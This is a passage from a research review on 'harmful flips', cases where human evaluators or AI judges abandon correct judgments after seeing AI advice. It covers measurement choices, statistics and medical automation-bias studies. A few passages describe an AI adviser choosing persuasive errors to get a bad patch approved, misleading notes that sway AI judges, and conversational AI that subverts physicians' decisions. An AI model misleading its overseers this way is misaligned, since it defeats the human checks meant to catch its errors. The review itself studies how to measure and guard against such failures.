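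Majority votes also reduce chance flips, and Brown and colleagues take the majority of three runs both with and without their misleading note. For the 90% judge, a majority of three is right 97.2% of the time, and harmful flips from chance alone fall from 9% of items to 2.7%. Voting helps much less on hard items. If the judge is right only 60% of the time, it lowers the rate of these flips from 24% to 22.8%, so a set of difficult items still needs a control.

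### Choosing the denominator

After separating the flips from the noise as far as possible, researchers must still choose what to divide them by. Suppose an evaluator answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 700 right. An aid then gives advice that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the evaluator was right. The advice contradicts 140 of the right answers, and the evaluator keeps 98 of them and changes 42. It corrects 240 of the wrong answers, and the evaluator accepts 144 of those corrections. The evaluator keeps every answer that the advice agrees with. Accuracy rises from 70% to 80.2%.

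| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful flips as a share of all cases | harmful flips ÷ all cases | 42/1,000 = 4.2% |
| Harmful flip rate | harmful flips ÷ correct unaided judgments | 42/700 = 6% |
| Switch fraction | switches to the aid's answer ÷ cases where evaluator and aid first disagree | 186/380 = 49% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | switches from a wrong answer to the aid's right one ÷ cases where the evaluator starts wrong and the aid is right | 144/240 = 60% |
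| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | right answers kept ÷ cases where the evaluator starts right and the aid is wrong | 98/140 = 70% |
| Yielding rate | 1 − RSR | 42/140 = 30% |

The same 42 flips can be reported as 4.2%, 6% or 30%, depending on the question. Someone deciding whether to deploy the aid needs the 4.2%, which shows how many verdicts it will spoil. The 6% is the chance that a correct judgment will be overturned. The 30% shows how well evaluators resist bad advice, and it is the best figure for comparing experiments in which the aid was wrong at different rates.

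Schemmer and colleagues introduced RAIR and RSR in 2023. Both measures leave out cases where the evaluator and the aid agree from the start. Von Felten and colleagues explain that in those cases nobody can tell whether a person who agrees with the AI is relying on it or on their own judgment. An ideal evaluator would score 100% on both measures.

The switch fraction is less informative, since it mixes good switches with bad ones. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logic questions and an AI adviser that was right on four questions in every six. After the first six questions, participants guessed how many they had got right. Those who guessed accurately and those who guessed too low had similar switch fractions, 53% and 50%. But their average RSRs were 41% and 67%, so their yielding rates were 59% and 33%. These averages are unreliable because each person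 saw only two wrong suggestions in that batch, and RSR is undefined (zero divided by zero) for anyone who was never initially right when the AI was wrong.

Even the same name can refer to different fractions. *When Interpretations Persist* (2026), a study of AI assistants that track where the user is looking, reports a "harmful-flip rate" over all 648 cases in which the assistant drew on three earlier predictions that were all wrong. That total includes cases the assistant would have got wrong anyway. If it would otherwise have been right in 60% of the 648 cases, dividing by only that 60% would make the rate two thirds higher.

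Brown and colleagues divide by correct unaided verdicts, but their note always contradicts the judge, so a judge whose verdict was correct always gets wrong advice. Their harmful flip rate is therefore also a yielding rate. It isn't comparable with the 15% from Friedman's diagnostic programs, which sometimes supported the participant's correct diagnosis. The two rates can differ widely. In Goddard's experiment with GPs, the harmful flip rate was about 10% and the estimated yielding rate was 34%.

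Older studies often report "over-reliance", which 13 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review measured in some form. The traditional definition includes people who already held the wrong view before seeing advice that supported it. RSR, by contrast, leaves out people who were right, received advice that agreed with them, and then changed to a wrong answer. These are harmful flips, though not cases of yielding, and they may be more common with long explanations or search results than with a one-word verdict. To capture them, researchers need to record the first answer, the advice and the final answer for every case, which gives eight combinations instead of four.

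### Could it be chance?

McNemar's test is the standard way to check whether a difference between helpful and harmful flips is larger than chance would produce. It ignores the cases that didn't flip and uses only the two counts:

(helpful flips − harmful flips)² ÷ (helpful flips + harmful flips)

For the 232 helpful and 117 harmful flips with Friedman's diagnostic programs, the statistic is 115²/349, or about 37.9. If both kinds of flip were equally likely and all flips were independent, it would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and reach 37.9 less than once in a billion experiments.

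This is strong evidence of a net gain, but it doesn't show whether 117 harmful flips is a lot. With 600 helpful flips and 485 harmful ones, the net gain would be the same and the statistic would be 12.2, still far above 3.84. Participants would have dropped 63% of their 764 initially correct diagnoses.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Each participant diagnosed nine cases, and a trusting one might be persuaded to change several diagnoses. A common correction divides the statistic by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of judgments in each cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between changes within a cluster. With *m* = 9 and *ρ* = 0.1, the statistic would fall from 37.9 to about 21.

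Correlation between judgments of the same case may matter more than correlation between judgments by the same participant. There were only 36 cases, so about 54 people diagnosed each one, and a program that misses the right disease for one of them will often miss it for the others. A correlation of 0.1 within cases would reduce the statistic to 6.0, and 0.2 would reduce it to 3.3, which is no longer significant. These correlations are hypothetical, and the real ones may be smaller. But an experiment with thousands of judgments can be much less conclusive than it looks if they cover only a few dozen cases.

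*Who Goes First?* calculates its uncertainty by resampling whole participants, and Yorke by resampling whole prompts with all their runs. Kokje and colleagues fit a statistical model that allows for differences among both participants and pairs of faces. This approach is preferable when the same people judge the same items.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* points out that if an AI judge almost always repeats its verdicts, even a handful of changes will be statistically significant, and nearly every test will appear to reveal a bias. The paper therefore also checks whether the effect exceeds a margin, such as five percentage points.

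When a study finds no harmful flips, the rule of three gives an upper limit on their true rate. If an event never occurs in *n* independent chances, its rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. So 300 correct judgments without a flip show only that the rate is below about 1%, since a true rate of 1% would produce no flips in 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of such studies. If the aid was wrong on only 30 of those 300 cases, the evaluators had 30 chances to give way to bad advice, and the rate at which they yield to it could still be almost 10%.

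### What a study should report

- The number of cases in each of the four cells, separately for right and wrong advice, and the denominator of every rate.
- How the researchers obtained the unaided judgment, and whether evaluators had already seen the aid on earlier cases.
- The harmful and helpful flips among evaluators who judged twice without the aid. For an AI judge, also the model version, the number of runs and the voting rule.
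- The number of evaluators and of distinct cases, with margins of error that allow for repeated use of both.
- If there were no harmful flips, the number of opportunities for one.

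## Can abandoning a correct judgment be reasonable?

Every harmful flip makes the final judgment worse, but it doesn't always mean that the evaluator reasoned badly. Evaluators who learn that a more reliable source disagrees with them will often do best to change their answer, even though some of the answers they give up will have been right.

### An evaluator who should always give way

Suppose an evaluator answers yes/no questions and is right 70% of the time. The aid is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the evaluator's, so it is no more likely to be wrong when the evaluator is right than when the evaluator is wrong. In 100 cases we would expect:

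| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator right** | 63 | 7 |
| **Evaluator wrong** | 27 | 3 |

The evaluator and the aid disagree on 34 cases, and the aid is right on 27 of them (79%). If the evaluator knows these figures but can't tell the disagreements apart, the best policy is to adopt the aid's answer every time. This raises accuracy from 70% to 90%, but the evaluator also abandons seven right answers, so harmful flips occur in 7% of all cases, or 10% of the correct unaided judgments.

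Ignoring the aid would prevent all seven harmful flips, but it would also prevent 27 corrections. Following the aid in a random half of the disagreements would halve the harmful flips, but accuracy would reach only 80%, and each harmful flip avoided would still mean losing almost four corrections.

The evaluator who always follows the aid gets as many answers right as anyone could with the same information, but scores terribly on the usual measures. The yielding rate is 100%, and von Felten and colleagues would count all seven harmful flips as over-reliance.

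Raees and Papangelis would still not call this appropriate reliance, because they think people who accept everything from an accurate system are merely complying with it. They have a point about oversight, even if the evaluator is behaving sensibly, because a person whose best policy is always to follow the aid adds nothing to it and can't catch its mistakes.

### Good decisions with bad outcomes

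Decision analysts routinely separate the quality of a decision from how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether other people do the same. They asked 20 students to rate decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. Across 140 pairs of ratings for cases that differed only in the outcome, students rated the successful decision higher in 44% and the failed one higher in 9%. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) is a preregistered replication with 692 people.

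Counting every harmful flip as a lapse by the evaluator is a mistake because it judges the decision only by its outcome. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give the example of two identical loan applications on which an AI gives identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, following the advice was appropriate only for the first loan, though nobody could have told the applications apart. They propose asking instead whether the AI was more likely than the person to be right, given what the person could know at the time.

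Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, want researchers to score each decision against the best response to the information that participants had. Carrying an umbrella after a forecast of rain can be the right choice even if the day stays dry. They examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of the 39 gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, to work out the best decision.

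Outcomes are still worth counting. As Baron and Hershey point out, they are fair evidence about a decision when we don't know what the decision-maker knew, and we can learn about the odds from a run of similar outcomes. We can learn little about an evaluator from one harmful flip, but we might learn a good deal from a hundred if we have a standard to compare them with.

### Following too often, or on the wrong cases

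Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) provide such a standard in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They treat the final verdict as a choice between the person's own first answer and the AI's recommendation.

Suppose the 100 questions fall into two recognisable kinds. The evaluator knows the subject of 40 of them well and is right on 97% of those. On the other 60, the evaluator is right only 52% of the time, little better than guessing. The evaluator's overall accuracy is still 70%, and the aid is still right on 90% of each kind.

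1. The *reliance level* is the switch fraction by another name, the share of disagreements in which the evaluator adopts the aid's answer.
2. The *rational baseline* is the best score available from always using the same source, without looking at individual cases. Here it is the aid's 90%.
3. The *rational benchmark* is the score of an ideal evaluator who looks at each case, knows how often each source is right on cases like it, and picks the better one. This evaluator keeps their own answers to the 40 familiar questions and takes the aid's answers to the other 60, for an accuracy of 92.8%. That means following the aid in 85% of disagreements, which is the appropriate reliance level.
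4. A real evaluator may follow the aid more or less often than that. The next step is to calculate what an ideal evaluator would score if forced to follow at the same rate, but free to choose the best cases for it. The gap between the benchmark and this score is the *reliance loss*.
5. Whatever gap remains between this score and the real evaluator's accuracy is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following the aid on the wrong cases.

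Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the benchmark minus the baseline (here 2.8 points), which is the most the pair could gain over its better member. The table shows the undivided losses, in percentage points.

| Evaluator | Reliance level | Accuracy | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss | Harmful flips, of all cases | Helpful flips, of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 85% | 92.8% | 0 | 0 | 3.1% | 25.9% |
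| Always follows | 100% | 90.0% | 2.8 | 0 | 7.0% | 27.0% |
| Follows at random, 85% of the time | 85% | 87.1% | 0 | 5.7 | 6.0% | 23.1% |
| Follows at random, half the time | 50% | 80.0% | 9.5 | 3.3 | 3.5% | 13.5% |

The third evaluator is exactly as willing to follow the aid as the ideal one but makes almost twice as many harmful flips. This person needs a way to recognise the familiar questions, and telling them to trust the aid less would be bad advice. The last evaluator makes barely more harmful flips than the ideal one but has by far the worst accuracy, so a low count of harmful flips doesn't prove that an evaluator knows when to follow the aid.

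### The charge of contradiction

Most researchers call reliance appropriate if people accept advice that turns out right and reject advice that turns out wrong. Guo and colleagues argue that this definition can lead to contradictory diagnoses. Human-AI teams often do better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow the AI too rarely. But most of the teams' errors come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people follow it too often.

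The first example, in which all disagreements look alike, can reproduce this. If the evaluator follows the aid in a random 90% of disagreements, accuracy is 88%. Of the 12 errors per hundred cases, 9.3 involve wrong advice that the evaluator accepted (6.3 harmful flips and three cases where both were wrong from the start), and only 2.7 involve right advice that the evaluator refused. By this tally the evaluator over-relies on the aid. But following the aid more often would raise accuracy, to as much as 90%, and following it less often would lower accuracy. The tally is correct about where the errors fall and is misleading only as a guide to what the evaluator should change.

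Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one of them, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made them over-rely on it. People did follow the AI more often than an ideal evaluator would have, but the resulting loss (reliance loss) was very small. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions (discrimination loss). In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal evaluator would have gained little from their answers. In the third experiment, on predicting re-arrest, having participants answer before they saw the AI's answer reduced reliance loss but slightly increased discrimination loss.

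These results depend on estimating how well an ideal evaluator could have done, which is hard when every case is different. For their main results, Guo and colleagues used an upper bound that in effect gives the ideal evaluator the answer key. In the first example, such an evaluator would score 97% and make no harmful flips, so this method brings back the hindsight that the framework is supposed to remove. But they also checked their conclusions with a more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases and finds the better source for each group.

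The split also helps interpret newer experiments. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct AI advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, with no measurable drop in how often they overrode wrong advice. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Overriding may have dropped by an amount too small to detect, in which case people may simply have become more willing to follow the AI.

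*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measured how much of the possible value of the available information people's decisions captured. The AI's predictions captured about 65%, the decisions of unaided people about 15%, and the decisions of people with the AI only about 30%. The paper connects the 30% figure to poor discrimination, though people who followed the AI too rarely would produce a similar figure.

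### What the argument takes for granted

The evaluator in the first example knows that the aid is right 90% of the time, but real evaluators seldom know an aid's accuracy. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, note that without this knowledge there is no single rational response to compare people with. Their 377 participants judged whether people in photographs were over 21, saw an AI's verdict, and judged again. About half had details of the AI's accuracy. In both groups, beliefs moved furthest when the AI contradicted someone who had been nearly certain. This doesn't mean that confident people reversed their judgments most often, because they also had the most room to move. But a standard model based on Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, predicts that beliefs move least when people are nearly certain.

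The assumption of independent errors matters less than it may seem when the evaluator is only choosing between two known track records. If the evaluator is right on 70% of yes/no questions and the aid on 90%, the aid is right in at least 75% of their disagreements however their errors overlap, and always following it gives 90% accuracy. The overlap does change the number of harmful flips, which can range from zero to 10% of cases.

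When an evaluator adds the aid's opinion to their own evidence, it is crucial that the two are independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. The chance of disease is 6.5% after one flag and 83% after two independent flags. A doctor who had decided against treatment when only they suspected the disease could reasonably change their mind when the AI flagged it too, and would be wrong about one time in six. But if the AI only repeats what the doctor saw in the same X-ray, the chance is still 6.5%, and treating the patient would be wrong more than nine times in ten.

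Amin and colleagues show that informative advice can't make an ideal reasoner worse on average, because an ideal reasoner allows for such overlap. People who count shared evidence twice can end up worse off. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found evidence of this among 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. They used each radiologist's unaided reading and the AI's prediction to estimate what an ideal reasoner would have concluded from both. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, but its help didn't improve their average performance. It helped them when they were unsure and harmed them when they were confident. In the researchers' model, giving the AI too little weight can't by itself make a diagnosis worse,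 but ignoring the overlap can. (Accuracy here means agreement with the pooled opinion of five chest specialists, since most of these conditions have no definitive test.)

An evaluator's average accuracy is also a poor guide to whether an answer they have just checked thoroughly is right. If the aid is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the evaluator's, the evaluator should keep any answer that has a better than 90% chance of being right. An answer with a 99% chance still has a 92% chance after the aid disagrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) makes the same point about people. Someone might think that Taylor is as likely as they are to judge correctly whether the planet is warming, and still be 95% sure that if the two of them disagree, Taylor is the one who is wrong. Kelly (2006) goes further in *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*,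 holding that after a thorough examination of the evidence, an equally capable person's dissent does not by itself undermine one's view.

This reply applies only to evaluators whose confidence is accurate, since someone can feel 99% sure without being right 99% of the time. It applies best where a check can settle the question. In Fok and Weld's example, a valid path drawn through a maze proves that there is a way out, whoever drew it. The AI judge that confirmed all 200 rows of a migrated database had this kind of evidence. The 70% and 90% example doesn't justify AI judges that state the right conclusion and then defer to a contrary note.

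The argument fails altogether when someone chooses the aid's errors in order to persuade. An adviser's 90% accuracy on ordinary cases is no evidence of its accuracy on the one case where it wants a bad patch approved. A convincing argument isn't good evidence either if the adviser could have produced one for either side. Suppose an evaluator has a 70% chance of being right, and an adviser can argue convincingly against 90% of wrong answers. If the adviser can also argue convincingly against 30% of right answers, a convincing argument lowers the evaluator's chance of being right to 44%, and switching is sensible. If that figure is 60%, the evaluator's chance of being right is still 61%, and the evaluator should keep the original judgment. An evaluator who knows only how convincing the argument feels can't tell which situation applies.

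### Comparing harmful flips with a rational number

Studies should therefore report the number of harmful flips observed next to the number a rational evaluator would have made, and do the same for helpful flips. If the observed number of harmful flips is well above the rational number, better training or presentation might prevent some of them. If the observed and rational numbers match for both kinds of flip, further improvement has to come from a better aid or new information.

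Goddard's prescribing experiment allows a rough version of this comparison. The advice was right more often than the GPs were, so someone who knew only the two overall accuracies should have followed it every time. That would have produced about 79 harmful flips and 181 helpful ones. The GPs actually made 27 harmful flips and 68 helpful ones, and they made fewer harmful flips mainly because they seldom changed their answers. This comparison treats all errors as equally harmful, and the rational policy may change if a wrong approval does more damage than a wrong rejection.

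The rational number also depends on what the rational evaluator knows. In the example with two kinds of question, it is 7% of all cases for someone who knows only the overall accuracies, 3.1% for someone who also recognises the familiar questions, and zero for someone with the answer key. A GP who could look up each drug in a reference book should have made far fewer than 79 harmful flips. A study that reports a rational number therefore has to state what information it assumes. This should be information that the study's evaluators had or could have obtained in the time available.

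## How does the rate change when the aid is wrong more often?

A harmful flip normally requires two things. The aid points to a wrong answer on a case the evaluator would have got right, and the evaluator gives way. The harmful flip rate is therefore roughly a product:

harmful flip rate ≈ (share of correct unaided judgments on which the aid is wrong) × (yielding rate)

The yielding rate is 100% minus RSR, the share of right answers that people keep when the aid contradicts those answers. The product doesn't count people who drop a right answer that the aid supported.

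Suppose evaluators abandon a correct judgment 30% of the time when the aid is wrong. An aid that is wrong on 5% of the cases they judged correctly overturns 1.5% of their correct judgments. If it is wrong on 30% of those cases, it overturns 9%, and if it is wrong on all of them, it overturns 30%. The rate rises because the aid is wrong more often, even though the evaluators are equally easy to persuade throughout.

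| Aid is wrong on | Yielding rate 10% | Yielding rate 30% | Yielding rate 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of correct judgments | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 30% | 3% | 9% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% | 30% | 60% |

A low harmful flip rate measured with a good aid is therefore a poor guide to the rate with a worse one. For example, a company might test an AI critic on routine patches. Its reviewers judge 300 patches correctly on their own, the critic is wrong about 15 of these, and the reviewers accept five of those errors. The harmful flip rate is only 1.7%, but the yielding rate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 62% because it rests on just 15 cases. If the company then uses the critic on unfamiliar code, where it is wrong 30% of the time, the same reviewers could lose from 3.5% to 18.5% of their correct judgments. This range assumes they yield as readily as before, which they may not.

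### Where the aid's errors fall

The first factor is the aid's error rate on the questions the evaluator got right, which can differ from its overall error rate. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, the aid's 200 errors were spread evenly, so 140 of them fell on the evaluator's 700 right answers and led to 42 harmful flips. If the aid mostly failed on questions the evaluator also finds hard, perhaps only 50 of its errors would fall on right answers, and the same 30% yielding rate would produce 15 harmful flips. In the worst case, all 200 errors would fall on right answers and produce 60 harmful flips. The harmful flip rate ranges from 2.1% to 8.6%, although the aid's accuracy is 80% in every case.

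*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) used an AI that was right on only 12 of the study's 21 X-ray examinations, although it had done well on its laboratory test set. The participants were 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays and in some hospitals also report on them. Each participant looked for abnormalities in up to three examinations of arms or hands, first alone, then with a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally with the AI's verdict and its confidence.

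The AI was wrong on nine of the 21 examinations (43%). Before seeing any AI output, the qualified radiographers were right 69% of the time on those nine and 51% of the time on the twelve the AI got right. The students' figures were 59% and 44%. If each examination counts equally, about half of people's correct initial judgments were therefore on examinations the AI got wrong, slightly more than its 43% error rate would suggest.

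Even this AI raised average accuracy, by 4.4 percentage points for students and 7.5 for radiographers. On the examinations it got wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points and radiographers' by 4.3, net losses of about 16% and 6% of their initially right answers. Students reported changing their minds more often than radiographers did (after 33% of the AI's verdicts, compared with 19%), but their average accuracy improved less.

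An aid can apparently be wrong very often and still improve accuracy on average. If the students kept behaving the same way, their net gain would disappear only when the AI was wrong on about 58% of examinations. Some of the gain may not have come from the AI, because participants gave their first answers one image at a time and their last after viewing the whole examination. Many also viewed the X-rays on a phone, which probably made their unaided answers worse than they would have been at work.

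### How readily people yield

The second factor varies at least as much as the first. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. The radiologists were given suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

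| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups are almost equally accurate when the suggestion is right, so a test with a very accurate aid would hardly show that one group resists bad advice better than another. With 30% of suggestions wrong, these percentages imply an overall accuracy of 62% for the inexperienced radiologists and 71% for the very experienced. If only 5% were wrong and the radiologists behaved the same way, the figures would be 77% and 80%.

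The experiment can't provide a harmful flip rate because it has no unaided readings. If the inexperienced group would have rated 60% of those 12 mammograms correctly without the aid, then wrong suggestions overturned at least two thirds of those correct ratings. Under the same assumption, they overturned at least a quarter of the very experienced group's correct ratings. That group had only five members, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher.

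Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, accepts that the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible, but not how large the effect is in routine screening. The AI was simulated, no patient's care depended on the answers, and real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. The last objection mainly concerns the first factor, because a lower error rate gives radiologists fewer chances to yield. They would not necessarily yield less often when they had the chance.

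Experiments that also test people without the aid confirm that people can give up a large share of their correct judgments. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. When the AI raised a false alarm, the inexperienced readers' "unremarkable" ratings fell from 19 of 30 to 7 of 30, so they abandoned the correct rating in at least 12 of 19 cases (63%). Some of these changes may have been only to a slightly more suspicious rating, not to a wrong diagnosis of an aneurysm. The moderately experienced readers' "unremarkable" ratings fell from 18 to 14, and the very experienced readers' stayed at 19.

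Lyell and colleagues tested prescribing alerts on 120 medical students and included scenarios with no alerts. Every scenario contained one dangerous prescription. The students missed it 49% of the time without alerts, 8% with correct alerts, and 78% when the software failed to flag it. They withheld a safe medicine in 7% of the scenarios without alerts and in 64% of those with a false alarm about it.

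These averages imply that the students missed at least 56% of the errors they would have caught alone, and gave up at least 61% of the safe prescriptions they would have written. Lyell and colleagues had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong, and had given them a drug reference that would show whether an alert was correct. Interruptions and longer scenarios made no detectable difference, so it's hard to blame a heavy workload.

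The answer can also depend on which of an evaluator's decisions are counted. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* examined trainee radiologists who received wrong AI estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they placed in the right BI-RADS category, they still followed the AI to the wrong plan for the patient. Counting only the categories would miss all of these errors. For an oversight protocol, the decision to count is presumably the one that takes effect, such as whether to merge the patch.

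### When the evaluator can ignore the aid

In the experiments so far, people saw the aid's output whether or not they wanted it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a randomized trial in which using the aid was optional. The trial ran in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult ordinary reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got error-free recommendations. The other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

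Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The score included the evidence physicians gave for and against each diagnosis and the next steps they proposed. For the top diagnosis alone, accuracy was 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

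These averages cover all six patients, including three for whom both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the whole difference comes from the other three, where the group given bad advice must have been about 62% accurate, some 29 points below the other group. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the bad advice was probably larger. Making an aid optional in effect adds a third factor to the product, the chance that the evaluator looks at it.

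Harmful flips may not account for all of the 29 points. The comparison group received correct advice rather than no advice, so part of the gap could be help that the other physicians never received. That part may be small. In a different trial, by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. If correct advice helped the Pakistani physicians as little, the errors caused most of their gap. But the two trials had different patients and physicians, and only a third group without AI in the Pakistani trial could show how much of the gap the errors caused.

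Nor does the trial measure what the training was worth, since everyone had it. Untrained physicians might have done much worse. (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a further trial, of a possible remedy, with 72 AI-trained physicians.)

### Better aids may get less scrutiny

People may yield less to an aid that is wrong more often, because they notice its mistakes. During Rainey's study, participants' trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale, among both students and radiographers, even though they never learned the right answers. Conversely, people may check a reliable aid less and so miss more of the errors it does make.

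*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The finding is as much about how consistent the automation was as about how accurate it was. An aid that visibly fails from time to time may keep people checking its output, whatever its average accuracy.

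A plausible explanation is that checking takes effort and helps only when the aid is wrong. An evaluator who checks every answer finds an error about once in three checks if the aid is wrong a third of the time, but only once in a hundred if it is wrong 1% of the time, and may then reasonably conclude that their time is better spent elsewhere. The aid in Skitka's flight simulator was rarely wrong, and participants missed many of the events it failed to announce. The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammography experiment may have had the same effect, but there was no comparison group that skipped them, so we can't tell.

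Eye tracking shows more directly what happens to people's attention. Taib and colleagues (2026), whose experiment Sánchez also reviews, had ten British breast-screening readers examine 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at fewer points on these images, and for less time, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report by the radiology news site AuntMinnie. This is evidence that people search less when an aid gives no warning, but the experiment didn't vary the AI's reliability, so it doesn't show whether they search less as the aid improves.

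The result is compatible with a more encouraging one from a Swedish screening trial in the same review, in which radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard procedure of two readers. The eye-tracking experiment used a test set deliberately filled with AI errors, which makes the first factor large. In ordinary screening, the benefit on the cancers that an AI marks can outweigh the harm on those it misses, so the trial's higher detection rate is not evidence that radiologists had become good at catching the misses.

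A modest improvement to an aid could increase the number of harmful flips if the evaluator starts yielding to it more often. Suppose an aid is wrong on 30% of the cases an evaluator had right, and the evaluator yields in 30% of those. The harmful flip rate is then 9%. If the developers reduce the aid's error rate on these cases to 20%, but the evaluator relaxes and yields 50% of the time, the harmful flip rate rises to 10%. But once the aid is wrong on fewer than 9% of these cases, the harmful flip rate will be lower than before even if the evaluator accepts everything the aid says.

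A much more accurate aid is still safer on this measure, but by less than its improvement in accuracy suggests. If the error rate drops from 30% to 5% and the yielding rate doubles from 30% to 60%, harmful flips fall from 9% to 3%, not to the 1.5% expected if the yielding rate had stayed the same. But in the cases the aid still gets wrong, the evaluator's chance of keeping a right answer drops from 70% to 40%.

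### People refuse good advice as well

Kahn and colleagues' study appears to provide strong evidence that bad advice should not be the main worry. They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of whom had attended university and were 25 or younger. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

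On the easier rounds with AI advice, the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and rejected correct advice in 45.1%. Cadets followed wrong advice less often (3.9%) but rejected correct advice almost as often (44.4%). At face value, both groups rejected correct advice at least five times as often as they followed wrong advice.

The 45% figure probably includes many people who didn't reject the AI's advice. Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. The number of participants and rounds implies about 1,560 easy trials with AI advice for the public and 524 for the cadets. The analysis covers 1,592 and 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant from the start. Someone who answered correctly, saw the AI agree, and kept the answer would then count as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues caution that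 participants who didn't switch may have been confident in their first answer.

When the AI was wrong, an estimated 18.2% of the public and 8.3% of cadets switched to its answer. There were only two possible answers, so everyone who switched must have started with the right one. But these percentages also count participants who were already wrong and couldn't make a harmful flip. In the practice rounds, the public were right 52% of the time and cadets 77%. If those rates carried over to the main task, the yielding rates among people who started with the right answer were very roughly 35% and 11%.

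Military training may explain part of that difference, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the cadets were also better at the task, knew more about AI, and took part three years later. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, whereas the description made hardly any difference to the public. The description carried no information about the adviser's accuracy, because the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

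Other studies give better evidence that people refuse good advice. By the earlier estimate, Goddard's GPs left about 113 of 181 available corrections unused. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, 16 points more than the physicians who could consult it. A low yielding rate can therefore come from a general reluctance to change one's mind, which also makes people miss corrections, and they miss more as the aid improves. Physicians' reluctance seems to offer little protection against AI help meant to mislead them. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful decisions rose from 2% to 49%.

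## Which kinds of AI help mislead people who check AI output?

How easily AI help sways evaluators depends partly on its form. Researchers at Google DeepMind compared search results, which leave evaluators to draw their own conclusions, with a verdict accompanied by an explanation. The verdict with an explanation swayed people more, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

### What an average over experiments hides

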